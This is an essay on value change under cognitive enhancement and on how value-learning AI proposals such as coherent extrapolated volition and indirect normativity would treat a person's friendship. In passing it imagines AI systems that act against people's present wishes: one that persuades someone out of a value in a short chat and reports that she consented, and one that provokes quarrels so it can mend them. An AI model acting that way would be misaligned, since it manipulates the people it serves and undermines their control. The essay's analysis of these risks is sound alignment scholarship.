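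They accept that people can often give the explanation the test demands. Agar's view suggests one such explanation, which is that Carla's friendships, jokes and plans have grown up around her present level of intelligence, so a big change in either direction would disrupt them. Similarly, someone may refuse to move to a larger or smaller house just because they have a life in their current one, even if they don't think it is the ideal size.

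This explanation works better for Carla than for a child who hasn't been born. If parents chose higher intelligence for their daughter from the start, she would form her friendships at that level and have no earlier attachments to lose. A person could therefore think it wrong for Carla to have the operation but fine for future generations to be born with the same abilities.

The test also has less force against Agar than against someone who rejects all enhancement. He accepts moderate improvements, so he doesn't claim that we are already at the best level. Showing that a little more of something would help doesn't show that a vast amount more would. Anyone who uses the reversal test to defend the surgeon's largest operation has to show that the benefits continue up to that level. Clarke (2016) also argues that the test is useful in fewer situations than Bostrom and Ord recognise, and that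 they overlook one way to provide the explanation it requires.

### What real changes do to people

Nobody has undergone radical cognitive enhancement, but people go through other large changes, and their experience is some guide to how much Carla should trust her forebodings.

Bostrom notes that many able-bodied people say they would rather die than live with paralysed legs, but that most people who become paraplegic find their lives worth living. He also cites a study that asked 414 hospital patients aged 80 to 98 how much of their remaining life they would give up for excellent health. About 41% wouldn't give up any, and another 28% would trade at most one month in twelve. People answering on the patients' behalf had expected them to trade considerably more. So if Carla shudders at the thought of being a superintelligence, her reaction may be poor evidence of how she would experience that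 life.

These findings are about how much people value their lives, though, not whether their values stayed the same. For example, a man who can no longer walk may still love the same people.

Treatment for depression is closer to what the surgeon offers, because it can alter both the brain and what a person cares about. Bostrom mentions someone whose chemical imbalance has left her persistently suicidal, and who recovers her ability to enjoy things and take an interest in life. Suppose she had stopped answering a friend's calls and now wants to see that friend again. Most people would say the treatment restored her values, even though she didn't reason her way to the change. While she was ill, she may have wished she could care. Carla doesn't wish to care less about her friend, so she can't call it a recovery if the operation makes her do so.

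Circumstances can change people's values without cognitive enhancement. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Open for Debate, 2021), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew cites research by the psychologist Anat Bardi suggesting that emigrants' values shift towards those of the society they join. Greater intelligence would probably change the company Carla keeps. If she spent her time with other enhanced people who found old friendships quaint, she might come to agree with them for the same reason emigrants' values shift. Her friend could then reasonably attribute the change to her new company rather than to her intelligence.

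The speed of a change may matter as well. Uehiro Centre's *Effort, psychological continuity, human enhancement and superintelligence* compares a racist who gradually changes his mind through reflection and experience with one who takes a pill and wakes up without his prejudice. Both end up equally good, but many more thoughts, intentions and decisions connect the first man to his earlier self. The essay argues that a sudden break loses some of what matters in survival, much as a severe stroke does. It concludes that Carla should prefer to become more intelligent over thirty years than overnight, even if the result would be exactly the same.

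Most of us would still want the racist to take the pill if he would never change otherwise. Continuity is one good among others, and whether he changes also affects his neighbours.

### Choosing on behalf of a later self

The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches a person something they could learn only by having it and also changes the standards by which they judge it. Having a child is a common example. Blackford explains that such a choice leaves people unsure whether to follow their current preferences or the ones they would have afterwards. Carla can't find out in advance what her enhanced life would be like, and if she has the operation and approves of the result, she will be judging it by standards the operation gave her.

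Pettigrew suggests that Carla should think of herself as a group of past, present and future selves. The present Carla decides for the whole group. Her future selves will have to live with the decision, so she should give their values some weight, although she may give more to her own. She may also owe something to her past selves. If she gave up a job abroad at twenty to stay near her friend, the present Carla has enjoyed the results of that sacrifice and perhaps shouldn't treat it as worthless.

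Suppose, using invented numbers and leaving out her past selves, that the present Carla gives 8 points to staying as she is and 3 to life after the operation, while the enhanced Carla would give her own life 10. If both selves have equal weight, the operation scores 6.5, so Carla should refuse. The operation scores above 8 only if the enhanced self has more than about 71% of the weight.

Pettigrew doesn't think morality or reason fixes the exact weights Carla should give her different selves, so she could weight them by how long they last. If she has 40 years left as an ordinary woman but would live for 1,000 after the operation, her enhanced self gets about 96% of the weight and easily outweighs her ordinary self. But it would get the same weight if the operation made her ecstatically happy to count grains of sand for a thousand years. She needs some way to discount the approval of a self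 whose values came about in the wrong way.

Blackford thinks that we have no real alternative to acting on our present desires and values, but that these already include some openness to change. A child usually wants to become an adult, even though she senses that adults care about different things. Blackford calls this sort of change "aspiration", the philosopher Agnes Callard's term for trying to acquire values that one can only partly appreciate so far. Someone training to be a doctor can watch doctors at work, ask them questions, and form a rough idea of the person she will become.

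Carla can't do any of that if nobody has had the operation. Blackford says radical enhancement would be less like training to be a doctor and more like a trip to find oneself, but with much higher risks. He therefore recommends taking small steps and pausing after each to see how things are going. The first people to take a step could also tell others what it was like.

A pause helps only if Carla compares herself with who she was before the first step. Suppose each step makes her care about her friend 10% less, and each time she thinks the small loss is worth the gain. After ten steps she cares about 35% as much as she did originally, and after twenty only 12%. She never agreed to lose most of the friendship. Bostrom's conditions that the changes be gradual and that she choose each one don't rule this out. She could protect herself by writing down at the beginning what she wasn't prepared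 to lose, and by asking her friend to tell her if she seemed to be losing it.

### Values that last too well

Carla might want the surgeon to guarantee that the operation won't change any of her values. Stoner (2020), in *Stable Strategies for Personal Development*, gives a reason to be wary of such a guarantee. He discusses a short story by Eileen Gunn about Margaret, an office worker who wants above all to be the boss. She buys an insect-based genetic enhancement, which gives her a tongue like a stiletto and, eventually, compound eyes. By the end of the story, she has bitten off her boss's head and thinks this should help her career. The enhancement has also made her less patient and less interested in other people.

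Margaret gets what she asked for. According to Stoner, her mistake was to make herself better at pursuing values that didn't suit her. If she had been less successful, she might have become fed up with office life and found something she liked more. He thinks we are all in a similar position, and cites psychologists' work on the "end of history illusion", in which people of all ages say they have changed a lot but expect to change little in the future. At sixteen, Stoner was serious about soccer and would have loved to be stronger, more agile and less curious about everything else. He gave up soccer before he was eighteen, and is relieved that he couldn't buy those enhancements.

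One reply is that Margaret's enhancement served a single career, whereas greater intelligence would be useful in almost any life. Stoner answers that narrower enhancements are likely to come first, and that even a broad one such as eternal youth favours some ideas of a good life over others. His answer seems weaker for intelligence than for insect parts, because a more intelligent Margaret would have had a better chance of noticing that she didn't enjoy being in charge.

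Still, Carla shouldn't ask the surgeon to freeze her values. If she learned that her friend had been cruel to her for years, she would want to be able to care less about the friend.

### When to trust a change in advance

Carla therefore wants to allow changes that improve her understanding of what she values and refuse changes that merely replace those values. In *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, London and Mohseni (2025) use decision theory to work out when people should expect to gain by refining their values before they act.

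Their central result depends on splitting an option into more specific ones. Suppose Carla thinks a Saturday with her friend is worth 6 and a Saturday alone with a book is worth 5. When she thinks harder about the first option, she realises it could mean a walk by the river, worth 9, or a trip to a crowded shopping centre, worth 3. Each is equally likely if she leaves the day to chance, so the average is still 6, but now she can suggest the walk and get 9.

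In general, let *u*₁ and *u*₂ be the values she will give to the two versions of an option *A* after thinking, and let *q* be the probability of the first version given that she chooses *A*. London and Mohseni require that her present valuation equal the average she expects after thinking:

U₀(A) = E[*q**u*₁ + (1 − *q*)*u*₂]

They call this the refinement reflection principle. The better of two versions is always worth at least as much as a mixture of them, and worth more if they differ in value. So if *A* is her best current option and she thinks its two versions might differ in value, she should expect to do better by refining it first. She should keep thinking only as long as the next round is likely to be worth the time or effort it takes.

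Refinement can help friends as well as individuals. London and Mohseni describe an arborist and a baker who both want the same rare orange. They seem to be in conflict until they discover that one wants the seeds and the other the rind. Someone who better understands her own and her friend's values might find more such solutions, so greater intelligence could make Carla's friendship easier to keep up.

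A simpler example, which doesn't split the option, shows why the reflection condition matters. Option A is worth 6 to Carla and option B is worth 5. She expects that further reflection will show A to be worth either 9 or 3, with equal probability. The average is 6, so her present valuation matches what she expects to learn. If A turns out to be worth 9, she'll choose it, and otherwise she'll choose B and get 5. On average she gets 7, more than the 6 she would get by choosing A straight away.

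Now suppose A is keeping up her friendship, and Carla expects the surgeon's operation to lower how much she values it from 6 to 1. Because these valuations differ, the condition fails, and she can't use the result to decide whether to have the operation. The enhanced Carla would choose B and be glad she hadn't stuck with something worth 1, but by the present Carla's values, she would have given up something worth 6 for something worth 5.

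Even matching averages aren't enough. Imagine a pill that teaches Carla nothing but has an equal chance of raising the value she places on the friendship to 9 or lowering it to 3.

| What Carla does | Later value of A | Average result by her later values | Average result by her present values |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chooses A now | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Reflects first | 9 or 3 | 7 | 7, because she already trusts what reflection will tell her |
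| Takes the random pill first | 9 or 3 | 7 | 5.5 |
| Has the operation first | 1 | 5 | 5 |

The pill and the reflection produce the same later values. But after the pill, Carla drops the friendship half the time for no good reason, so by her present values she gets 6 half the time and 5 the other half. London and Mohseni wouldn't apply their theorem to the pill or the operation, because they set aside transformative experiences and deal only with "more precise specification of commitments that an agent already endorses".

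A prediction that she will value the friendship less can therefore give Carla opposite reasons, depending on how she expects the change to happen. If she is confident that careful reflection would show the friendship to be worth 1, and she trusts that reflection, she should lower her opinion of it today. If she thinks the operation would simply damage her ability to care, the same prediction is a reason to refuse the operation. The decision theory can't determine which of these is the case, so she has to settle that before applying it.

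It may help to look at how the change comes about. Ammann thinks some changes in values are unavoidable, because people keep meeting situations about which they have no settled view. But *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* distinguishes legitimate changes from illegitimate ones. One way to draw the line is by how far the person directed the change herself and whether she could have slowed or stopped it. Carla can stop whenever she likes if she gradually comes to love opera by going with a friend, but not if a sect drugs her until she loves it, even though she may enjoy the music just as much.

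This test doesn't depend on whether opera is worth loving, so Carla can use it without first deciding whose values are right. It also explains why she needn't give much weight to the thousand happy years of counting sand if she had no control over acquiring that desire. But free choice isn't enough if she doesn't understand what she is choosing. A legitimate change can also be sad. Carla might direct every step of her twenty years of study and still drift away from her friend, who would lose her.

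By this test, the surgeon's largest operation looks bad. It would happen all at once, Carla couldn't foresee the result, and by the time she could judge it she might no longer want to go back. She'd have less to fear from a small enhancement that wore off after a month. She could see her friend as usual during that month. Then, back to her ordinary self, she could decide whether to repeat it, based on what she still remembered and what her friend told her.

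## What should an AI that learns human values do about this?

If an AI works out what a vastly more intelligent version of Carla would want and acts on that, Carla gets no trial month. She never has the operation, but she has to live with the results of following the wishes of a version of herself who never exists.

Carla cares about many things that she never has occasion to act on, so an AI that served only the values she shows now would miss them. The AI has to predict most of a person's values from a limited sample of behaviour, which *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* calls the value generalization problem. The paper's solution is to infer some values from others. An AI that had seen Carla drive her friend to the hospital could guess that she'd want to hear about a new treatment, even if she had never asked about one.

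People also ask for the wrong thing by mistake. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, imagines a man called Fred who wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A would obey him without helping him. His decision is to take box A, but his volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, is to have box B, because he would choose box B if he knew where the diamond was.

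Hardly anyone would object to an AI that corrected Fred's guess. But the AI could also ask what Fred would want after years of study and a large increase in intelligence, and today's Fred might not recognise himself in the person he would become. Idealised reflection covers both cases, but the simulation-game argument raises a worry only about the second.

### Coherent extrapolated volition, clause by clause

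Yudkowsky's essay is about what goal a superintelligent AI should have, if somebody learned how to give it one. In his proposal, the AI would model people's minds, predict how their wishes would develop if the people improved in certain ways, and act where the predicted wishes strongly agreed.

| Phrase | What it adds | What it might do to Carla's friendship |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "knew more" | Facts the person lacks | She learns that her friend has been lying to her, or how affection evolved. |
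| "thought faster" | More time to think, and also more intelligence | She finds her friend's conversation unbearably slow. |
| "were more the people we wished we were" | Changes she would like to make to her own character | She becomes the patient friend she has always meant to be. |
| "had grown up farther together" | Years of living and arguing with other people who are also developing | She picks up the others' opinion of old friendships. |
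| "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated" | A say in which of her desires and traits count | She asks the AI to ignore any contempt that comes from boredom. |

Learning more would turn Carla against her friendship only if one of the new facts counted against it by her own standards. Yudkowsky denies that a physical explanation of what people care about makes those things less valuable.

The "thought faster" clause could much more easily lead the AI to the simulation-game verdict. In Yudkowsky's example, someone plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but after another week's thought would prefer a method that needs only three ropes and a teddy bear. This is harmless because the extra thinking changes only the means, and the person still wants the banana as much as ever. But Yudkowsky also extends the phrase to thinking smarter, with more computing power or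 more neurons. If premise 4 is true and great intelligence makes friendship look trivial, this clause requires the AI to find that out and take it into account.

The clause about the people we wish we were could exclude the verdict. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people, but his real reason is that he hates Steve. Fred also believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and he hopes to outgrow his own, so Yudkowsky wouldn't count the murder as part of Fred's volition. Carla is ashamed when she snaps at her friend and would like to be kinder. An AI that gave weight to this wish would have a reason to discount a future Carla who had become contemptuous.

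However, this protects only people who have such wishes. Suppose Carla's brother has always been embarrassed by needing other people and would love to be purely rational. The same clause would move him towards the simulation-game verdict, and he might welcome that.

The clause about growing up together also has an uncertain effect on Carla. Yudkowsky wants the AI to predict what she would become among other people, rather than alone in a padded cell. Their company might keep her affectionate, but if they were enhanced too and found friendship quaint, she might come to agree with them.

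Yudkowsky offers some protection against strange verdicts. He argues that a wish should have less force the greater its distance, meaning how hard it would be to explain to the person's present self. Fred's wish is close, because he would accept the truth about the boxes at once. The most distant wishes are ones the present self would find incomprehensible. As distance grows, a wish to promote something should lose force faster than a warning against something. Yudkowsky imagines an 80% chance that our distant future selves will attach a huge value to cheesecake, for reasons we can't grasp. That wouldn't justify filling people's lives with cheesecake now, but it would probably justify stopping anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have.

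Yudkowsky asks for less agreement when a warning rules out only a narrow range of futures. A defender of the simulation-game argument might also present its verdict as a warning, such as "Stop wasting your lives on friendship", but this would rule out nearly every future that anyone has hoped for, so it would need overwhelming agreement. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity could also cancel a weak, muddled one held by 60%, so a minority of idealised selves who still loved their friends might block a majority who were mildly bored.

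Carla shouldn't rely on these rules, though. Within days of writing them, Yudkowsky decided that they might not belong in the AI's first instructions. He feared that requiring broad agreement would make the programmers' own mistakes too hard to correct, and he wanted the AI to begin by asking what instructions people would prefer it to have. People's idealised selves could therefore reject the rules that present people were counting on to protect them.

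He also comes close to rejecting premise 5. He says the output of this process "has no moral authority", and that he wouldn't have to change his opinions to match it. Carla could accept this and still think her friendship was worthwhile, but that would be little comfort if the AI had meanwhile arranged the world on the assumption that it wasn't.

### A very long think

Christiano's *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012) tries to specify a goal of this kind precisely. Indirect normativity is Bostrom's term for giving an AI a way to find out what to value, rather than a list of values. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* expresses the general idea as a function *U*(*w*) that gives how good I would judge a possible world *w* to be after idealised reflection.

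Christiano's version, which is more specific, is described in *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem*. It begins with a mathematical model of one human brain and a description of an environment in which that brain would spend centuries reflecting on what is good. Whatever utility function the brain ends up with becomes the AI's goal. This definition can be exact even if nobody can carry out the calculation, just as the number of primes below 2 to the power of 2¹⁰⁰ is a definite number even though we can't work it out exactly. The hope is that the AI could estimate the brain's conclusion well.

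Christiano offered this as the first precise goal he knew of that wouldn't obviously have terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions. He didn't think it was an adequate way to control AI.

Suppose the model is of Carla's brain, and after three hundred years alone in a virtual library she writes down a function that gives friendship no value. She may have discovered something about friendship, or the isolation may have distorted her judgment. The definition makes her answer the goal in either case.

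Stuart Armstrong, a former researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, objects that proposals like this fail to distinguish two kinds of thinking. He considers it fairly safe to have ten copies of himself spend a week each on ten theorems and return a proof or a counterexample to each. He is much more worried about a copy who thinks about morality for ten thousand years, because value drift is then very likely. For cases in between, he suggests considering how long the thinking lasts, what the problem is, and how much information the thinker sends back.

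A proof is also useful to someone who doesn't trust the person who wrote it. If a copy of Armstrong goes mad during his week and sends back a nonsensical proof, the original Armstrong can find the faulty line. Nobody could check the claim "friendship is trivial" this way, because the reader would have to share the standards the copy used to reach it, and those standards may be what changed.

Wei Dai asked why anyone needed to solve value drift in advance, since the idealised thinker could spend the first few years working out how to avoid it. He thought a more urgent problem was that a person who thinks alone for even a few years would probably go crazy, so designers would have to start with a group of virtual people and decide how they should live together.

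Armstrong replied that he had already found problems in such schemes that other people hadn't expected. He thinks the scheme would have failed if one of those people had gone into the simulation. He'd trust few others with the job and barely trusts himself. He argues that if someone proposed locking AI safety researchers in a house without internet for ten years to see what they came up with, their colleagues would quickly spot the flaws. People are less critical when the house is a simulation, even though that would probably be more alienating. He thinks such a project is possible with careful planning, including help from psychologists and anthropologists.

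Wei Dai agreed that the social side was probably the hardest part. But he pointed out that the real world may soon become strange enough to change people's values too, so a well-designed virtual environment might be a safer place to think. His plan requires the group's members to notice their values drifting, even though each year they would judge by that year's standards. But Armstrong's caution wouldn't stop people's values from changing while the designers wait.

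Another participant suggested running many copies from slightly different starting points, for anywhere from a week to ten thousand years, and checking how much they agreed before reading their answers. He would worry less about a conclusion if most of the copies reached it.

### Would they agree?

*Convergence and Compromise* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the long-term future, gives several reasons to expect that people who reflected for a very long time would disagree. People with different moral views agree on a lot today, but often because things like health and wealth are useful for almost any purpose. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks people should get what they want can both support curing diseases. But with far better technology, the first might favour uniform bliss in which people hardly want anything, which the second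 would find dreadful.

At present, both have reason to encourage friendship, since friends give one another pleasure and people want to have friends. If engineers perfected the Joy Booth for humans, the two could come to disagree about friendship too.

Forethought also points out that people have done very little moral reflection so far, so their views could move much further apart as they do more. Two walkers who set out from the same place in directions one degree apart will be about 17 centimetres apart after ten metres, but about 1.7 miles apart after a hundred miles. Future people may also have different superintelligent advisers and alter their own minds in different ways, which would make some of their views diverge further.

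If there is an independent truth about value, it might bring people whose values have diverged back into agreement. Forethought thinks such a truth would make agreement more likely but wouldn't guarantee it, because the truth might be so alien to most people that they'd learn it and not care, or avoid learning it. If there is no such truth, people would have to choose how to reflect as well as what to value. For instance, they'd have to decide how much weight to give their first intuitions and how far from their present values they were willing to go. Forethought sees no reason why people with different starting points would all make the same choices.

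These doubts affect the two proposals differently. Yudkowsky's AI acts only where people's extrapolated wishes agree, so it has no mandate to eliminate friendship if reflective people disagree about its value. Christiano's AI adopts whatever goal one brain settles on. If that brain has a one in ten chance of reaching the simulation-game verdict, there is the same chance that the verdict becomes the AI's goal.

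People may also refuse to follow their idealised selves. Forethought describes someone about to buy their partner a birthday present. This person suspects that after countless years of reflection they could no longer justify giving their partner's interests special importance, and would want to spend the money differently. Few people would change their plans because of this. Forethought suspects that many would see their idealised self as an undesirably alien creature, a reaction the philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses at greater length.

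An AI that cared about what people want would have to take this reluctance into account. If Carla has thought carefully about it and doesn't want a superintelligent Carla to speak for her, that wish is one of her values too.

### Advice without power

One safeguard is to let the idealised self give advice and leave the decision to the actual person, much as in Railton's account of a person's good. The AI could tell Carla that a superintelligent version of her would probably find the friendship dull, and explain why. She could still choose to keep the friendship.

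In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer shows the harm this can do. He writes imaginary memoirs by humans who serve ants, with each group aligned in a different way. In one, the humans may pass on information but not intervene. They manage to tell the ants where to find food. When a fungus later spreads through the colonies, the humans understand infectious disease but have no way to explain it to the ants, and the ants die.

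People can learn much more from a superintelligence than ants can from us, but some advice would be hard to convey. Forethought compares it to explaining the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE. If the actual Carla can't understand the idealised Carla's reasons, she can only defer to them or ignore them. An adviser that could cure her friend but wasn't allowed to would also be a poor helper.

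Advice may have too much influence as well as too little. Armstrong (2017) observes in *New circumstances, new values?* that hardly anyone objects to a pleasant ten-minute conversation with someone who disagrees with them, while most people object to brainwashing. An AI might be able to brainwash someone through such a conversation. Nobody knows how hard it would be to rewrite a person's goals in ten minutes, and people have fallen in love in less time. If Carla agreed to a short chat about her friendship and no longer cared about the friendship afterward, the AI could truthfully report that she had consented to the chat and was happy with the result.

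So an adviser needs limits on how it persuades, even if it is banned from acting. Armstrong's earlier suggestion to restrict how much information the AI sends back would help. A one-word answer to "Is this mole cancerous?" gives the AI little room to reshape Carla's character, while a long talk about the meaning of her life, which she may want, gives it much more.

### Fifty small steps

Perhaps an AI trying to follow Carla's values as they develop should do so gradually, taking each step only if Carla, as changed by the previous steps, approves. If each step reduced her concern for her friend by 10%, she would soon lose most of it. So suppose she is stricter and accepts only changes that preserve at least 95% of her current concern. The table shows the share of her original concern that would remain if every step reduced it by the full 5% allowed.

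| Steps | Each step keeps 95% | Each step keeps 99% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 60% | 90% |
| 20 | 36% | 82% |
| 50 | 8% | 61% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 37% |

After fifty approved steps, Carla cares about her friend 8% as much as she did at the start. An even stricter rule slows the loss but doesn't stop it.

The losses mount up like this only if the steps all go in the same direction. If each step was as likely to raise her concern by 5% as to lower it by 5%, she'd typically end with about 94% of the original, and about two-thirds of the time she'd have between 70% and 127%. The danger is greatest when something pushes her concern steadily down. Rising intelligence could do that if every increase made her friend's conversation slightly more predictable. An AI could also do it if indifferent people were easier for it to satisfy.

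Approval of each step would mean more if the AI also had to show why the step was an improvement. London and Mohseni's result about refining values before acting applies to changes that a person already trusts, so it doesn't cover a steady loss of affection for no reason. Carla could also set a limit before the first step, as she could with the surgeon. If she insisted on keeping 80% of her original concern, she'd allow four steps, which would leave her with 81%, and refuse the fifth. But then her present values would determine which changes are allowed, which has its own problems.

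### Vetoes and old mistakes

Yudkowsky considers appointing a "Last Judge", a tolerant and broad-minded person who would look at the future the AI was about to create and answer only yes or no. He thinks the programmers should be able to stop the process but not adjust it to suit themselves, and writes, "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." With such a judge, the AI could act on the simulation-game verdict only if a person who presumably has friends approved the resulting future.

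His main worry about the idea is that a good future would shock the judge too, and that a Last Judge from 1800 could easily have rejected the America of 2000. He imagines showing that America to Americans in 1800. Some would be horrified that the federal government had overruled the states on slavery. Even most abolitionists would have been disgusted by interracial marriage, and might have wondered whether abolition was a good idea if it led to this.

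We may have similar blind spots. Yudkowsky wonders whether later generations will see some ordinary practice of ours as we see slavery, and his candidates include sending children to school and keeping chimpanzees in cages. If an AI permanently blocked whatever our present values oppose, it might preserve such a practice forever. People usually call this worry lock-in, the opposite of value drift. According to Forethought, early lock-in could prevent a very good future even if nearly everyone eventually came to want one.

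Moral mistakes are especially likely to persist when their victims can't protest. Forethought notes that many groups won better treatment by protesting and going on strike, which chickens can't do. Engineers could also design digital minds that never complain. Giving present people a veto would do little to help anyone they overlook.

A veto might block improvements as well as corruptions. To use invented numbers, suppose an idealised process recommends 100 changes to our values, of which 80 are improvements and 20 are corruptions. People today veto whatever shocks them, which includes 30% of the improvements and 90% of the corruptions. They reject 42 changes, 24 of which are improvements. They also accept two corruptions, perhaps because these were presented in a pleasant way.

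Wrongly blocking a change can be easier to reverse than wrongly allowing one, though. If people keep a harmless custom for another twenty years, they can still drop it later, but if they let an AI remove everyone's capacity for affection, nobody may be left who wants it back. This favours vetoes that expire or that people can lift after further argument, with the longest delays for changes that nobody could undo. It doesn't favour delay where the present practice is doing grave harm. An enslaved person in 1800 couldn't have been expected to wait until everyone else accepted abolition.

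Friendship is a much easier case than slavery. The usual reason for overturning an old value is that it harms people whose complaints others failed to hear or understand. A particular friendship can harm people, for instance when an official gives jobs to his friends. But the simulation-game argument against friendship in general is that it is too simple to be impressive, not that it harms anyone.

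### Stretching old concepts

Armstrong takes another approach in his own work, starting from the concepts people already have and trying to extend them when the world changes. In *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, an interview on the AI safety research podcast AXRP, he says that a model "splinters" when the concepts behind a goal break down. Concept extrapolation means carrying those concepts over into the new situation. Physicists did this with energy, which meant something slightly different after Einstein but was recognisably the same idea.

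An old concept can develop into more than one new concept. The everyday idea of temperature led to both the physicist's precise quantity and the scientific study of how hot or cold people feel. Armstrong describes a simple AI example in which every picture of a smiling person has "happy" written on it and every picture of an unsmiling person has "sad". An AI that learns from these can't tell whether its task is to recognise the faces or the words. When it sees a smiling face marked "sad", the face and the word indicate different answers, and it should produce both possible versions of its task instead of settling on one.

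Friendship could split in the same way. Today, close friends usually enjoy each other's company and understand each other about equally well. If Carla had the surgeon's largest operation and still loved her friend, the affection would remain but the equal understanding would not. An AI that took friendship to be a meeting of equal minds would conclude that theirs was over, while one that took it to be mutual affection would conclude that nothing important had ended. A cautious AI would notice that both readings fit everything it had learned, ask the two women, and avoid damaging either their affection or their ability to understand each other while it waited.

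Concept extrapolation makes it harder for an AI to adopt the simulation-game verdict without noticing, because the AI has to treat "a friendship worth having requires a superintelligent friend" as one possible extension among several. But Armstrong says in his AXRP interview that no theory shows that concept extrapolation has to work or that it has to fail. In some cases, there may be too many possible extensions, and the consequences of choosing badly may be too serious.

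An AI can also be too cautious. Armstrong's favourite example of a successful extension starts with the statement that "all men are created equal" and ends with votes for women. He thinks the first leads fairly directly to the second, even though the statement's writers intended something very different. An AI that stayed as close as possible to their intentions would have stopped well short of votes for women.

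### Human nature as an anchor

Armstrong doesn't believe there is a true essence of human values for an AI to find. *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* proposes a firmer starting point by defining human values as the preferences about outcomes that humans evolved to have as social animals. It has the AI study these preferences like any other fact about a species. Attachment to friends and allies is as much a part of human nature as liking warm weather, so under this definition the AI can't conclude that humans don't really value friendship just because a more intelligent creature wouldn't.

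The essay admits that evolved values leave many questions open. They clearly rule out killing everybody, but they don't rank every possible outcome, so very different societies could fit them equally well. An AI that learned these values would know, for example, that Carla probably wants friends, but not whether she should spend Saturday with them or with her mother.

A commenter objected that human values conflict and include a taste for dominance. The commenter added that an AI that derived its values from our evolution would probably learn to favour one tribe over others. The author replied that he meant only the values the great majority of people share. But favouring one's own group is also very widely shared, so the AI would still need some other way to decide which parts of human nature to encourage.

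The essay also raises the problem of values that no longer suit our surroundings. Our ancestors did well by eating all the sugar and fat they could find, but people with the same tastes now get diabetes. The author expects an AI to ask whether it should serve the tastes we have or those we'd have if we had evolved for the modern world. He thinks that in such cases it may have to use something like coherent extrapolated volition after all, though perhaps extrapolating only so far.

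This could lead an AI back to the simulation-game verdict through a poor comparison. If machines provided all our food, protection and medical care, the AI might class the need for friends with the craving for sugar, as a leftover from a time when people without allies died. But most people who crave sugar also want to avoid diabetes, so they have their own reason to want the craving controlled. Carla doesn't want friends in order to survive, and without the survival benefits she would still have nearly everything she values about friendship.

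### What would the ants want?

A smarter party might get around all these safeguards in ways the less intelligent party can't foresee. In another of Conitzer's memoirs, the ants have humans who enjoy killing anteaters. The humans breed vast numbers of anteaters, release them beside the colonies, and spear them at the last moment. The ants couldn't have forbidden this because they have no concept of a farm. An AI that took satisfaction in mending friendships might likewise start quarrels by methods that no human had thought to rule out.

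Other ants try to prevent such surprises by making the anthill sacred. Humans may do whatever they like elsewhere, but they may not move or alter the hill. The humans build laboratories on Mars, guard against new diseases, and plan how to steer the Earth as the sun changes, while the ants carry on as before. Conitzer thinks some people might find this acceptable, but he wonders whether the ants would have liked to live on other planets, even in slightly different hills. A rule that an AI must never touch human friendship could have the same drawback, because it might stop the AI from helping Carla stay close to a friend who moved to another star.

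The last group of humans sets up a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences, which tries to work out what ants would want if they understood what humans understand. After much controversy, it decides that some ants would like to travel at nearly the speed of light to watch other colonies develop faster. The humans build the spaceships. The narrator, a lowly engineer, mentions that the Council has moved on to puzzles in quantum physics.

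Conitzer doubts that the Council's question has an answer, because an ant that could understand it would have to be very unlike an ant. If the Council gave up on the question and maximised the ants' pleasure minus their pain, he says, it would be following its own view of what is good for ants more than anything the ants wanted. An AI faces the same problem when it asks what Carla would think of friendship if her mind were as far beyond its present state as it now is beyond an ant's. The answer may depend more on how the AI builds the enhanced mind than on Carla's character.

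He adds that many alignment researchers may have a smaller gap in mind, in which people could still weigh in on decisions with enough effort and help. In that case, the AI could ask Carla more of these questions directly.

Even with the larger gap, treating the ants' fungus doesn't require a Council. Ants already work to keep their colonies alive, and a human cure would help them do that, even though no ant could understand it. An AI could help Carla in the same way. It could cure her friend with medicine that neither woman will ever understand, without first finding out what a superintelligent Carla would think of the friendship. If it suspected that a superintelligent Carla would find the friendship trivial, it could tell the actual Carla if she asked, and let her decide whether to visit on Thursday.
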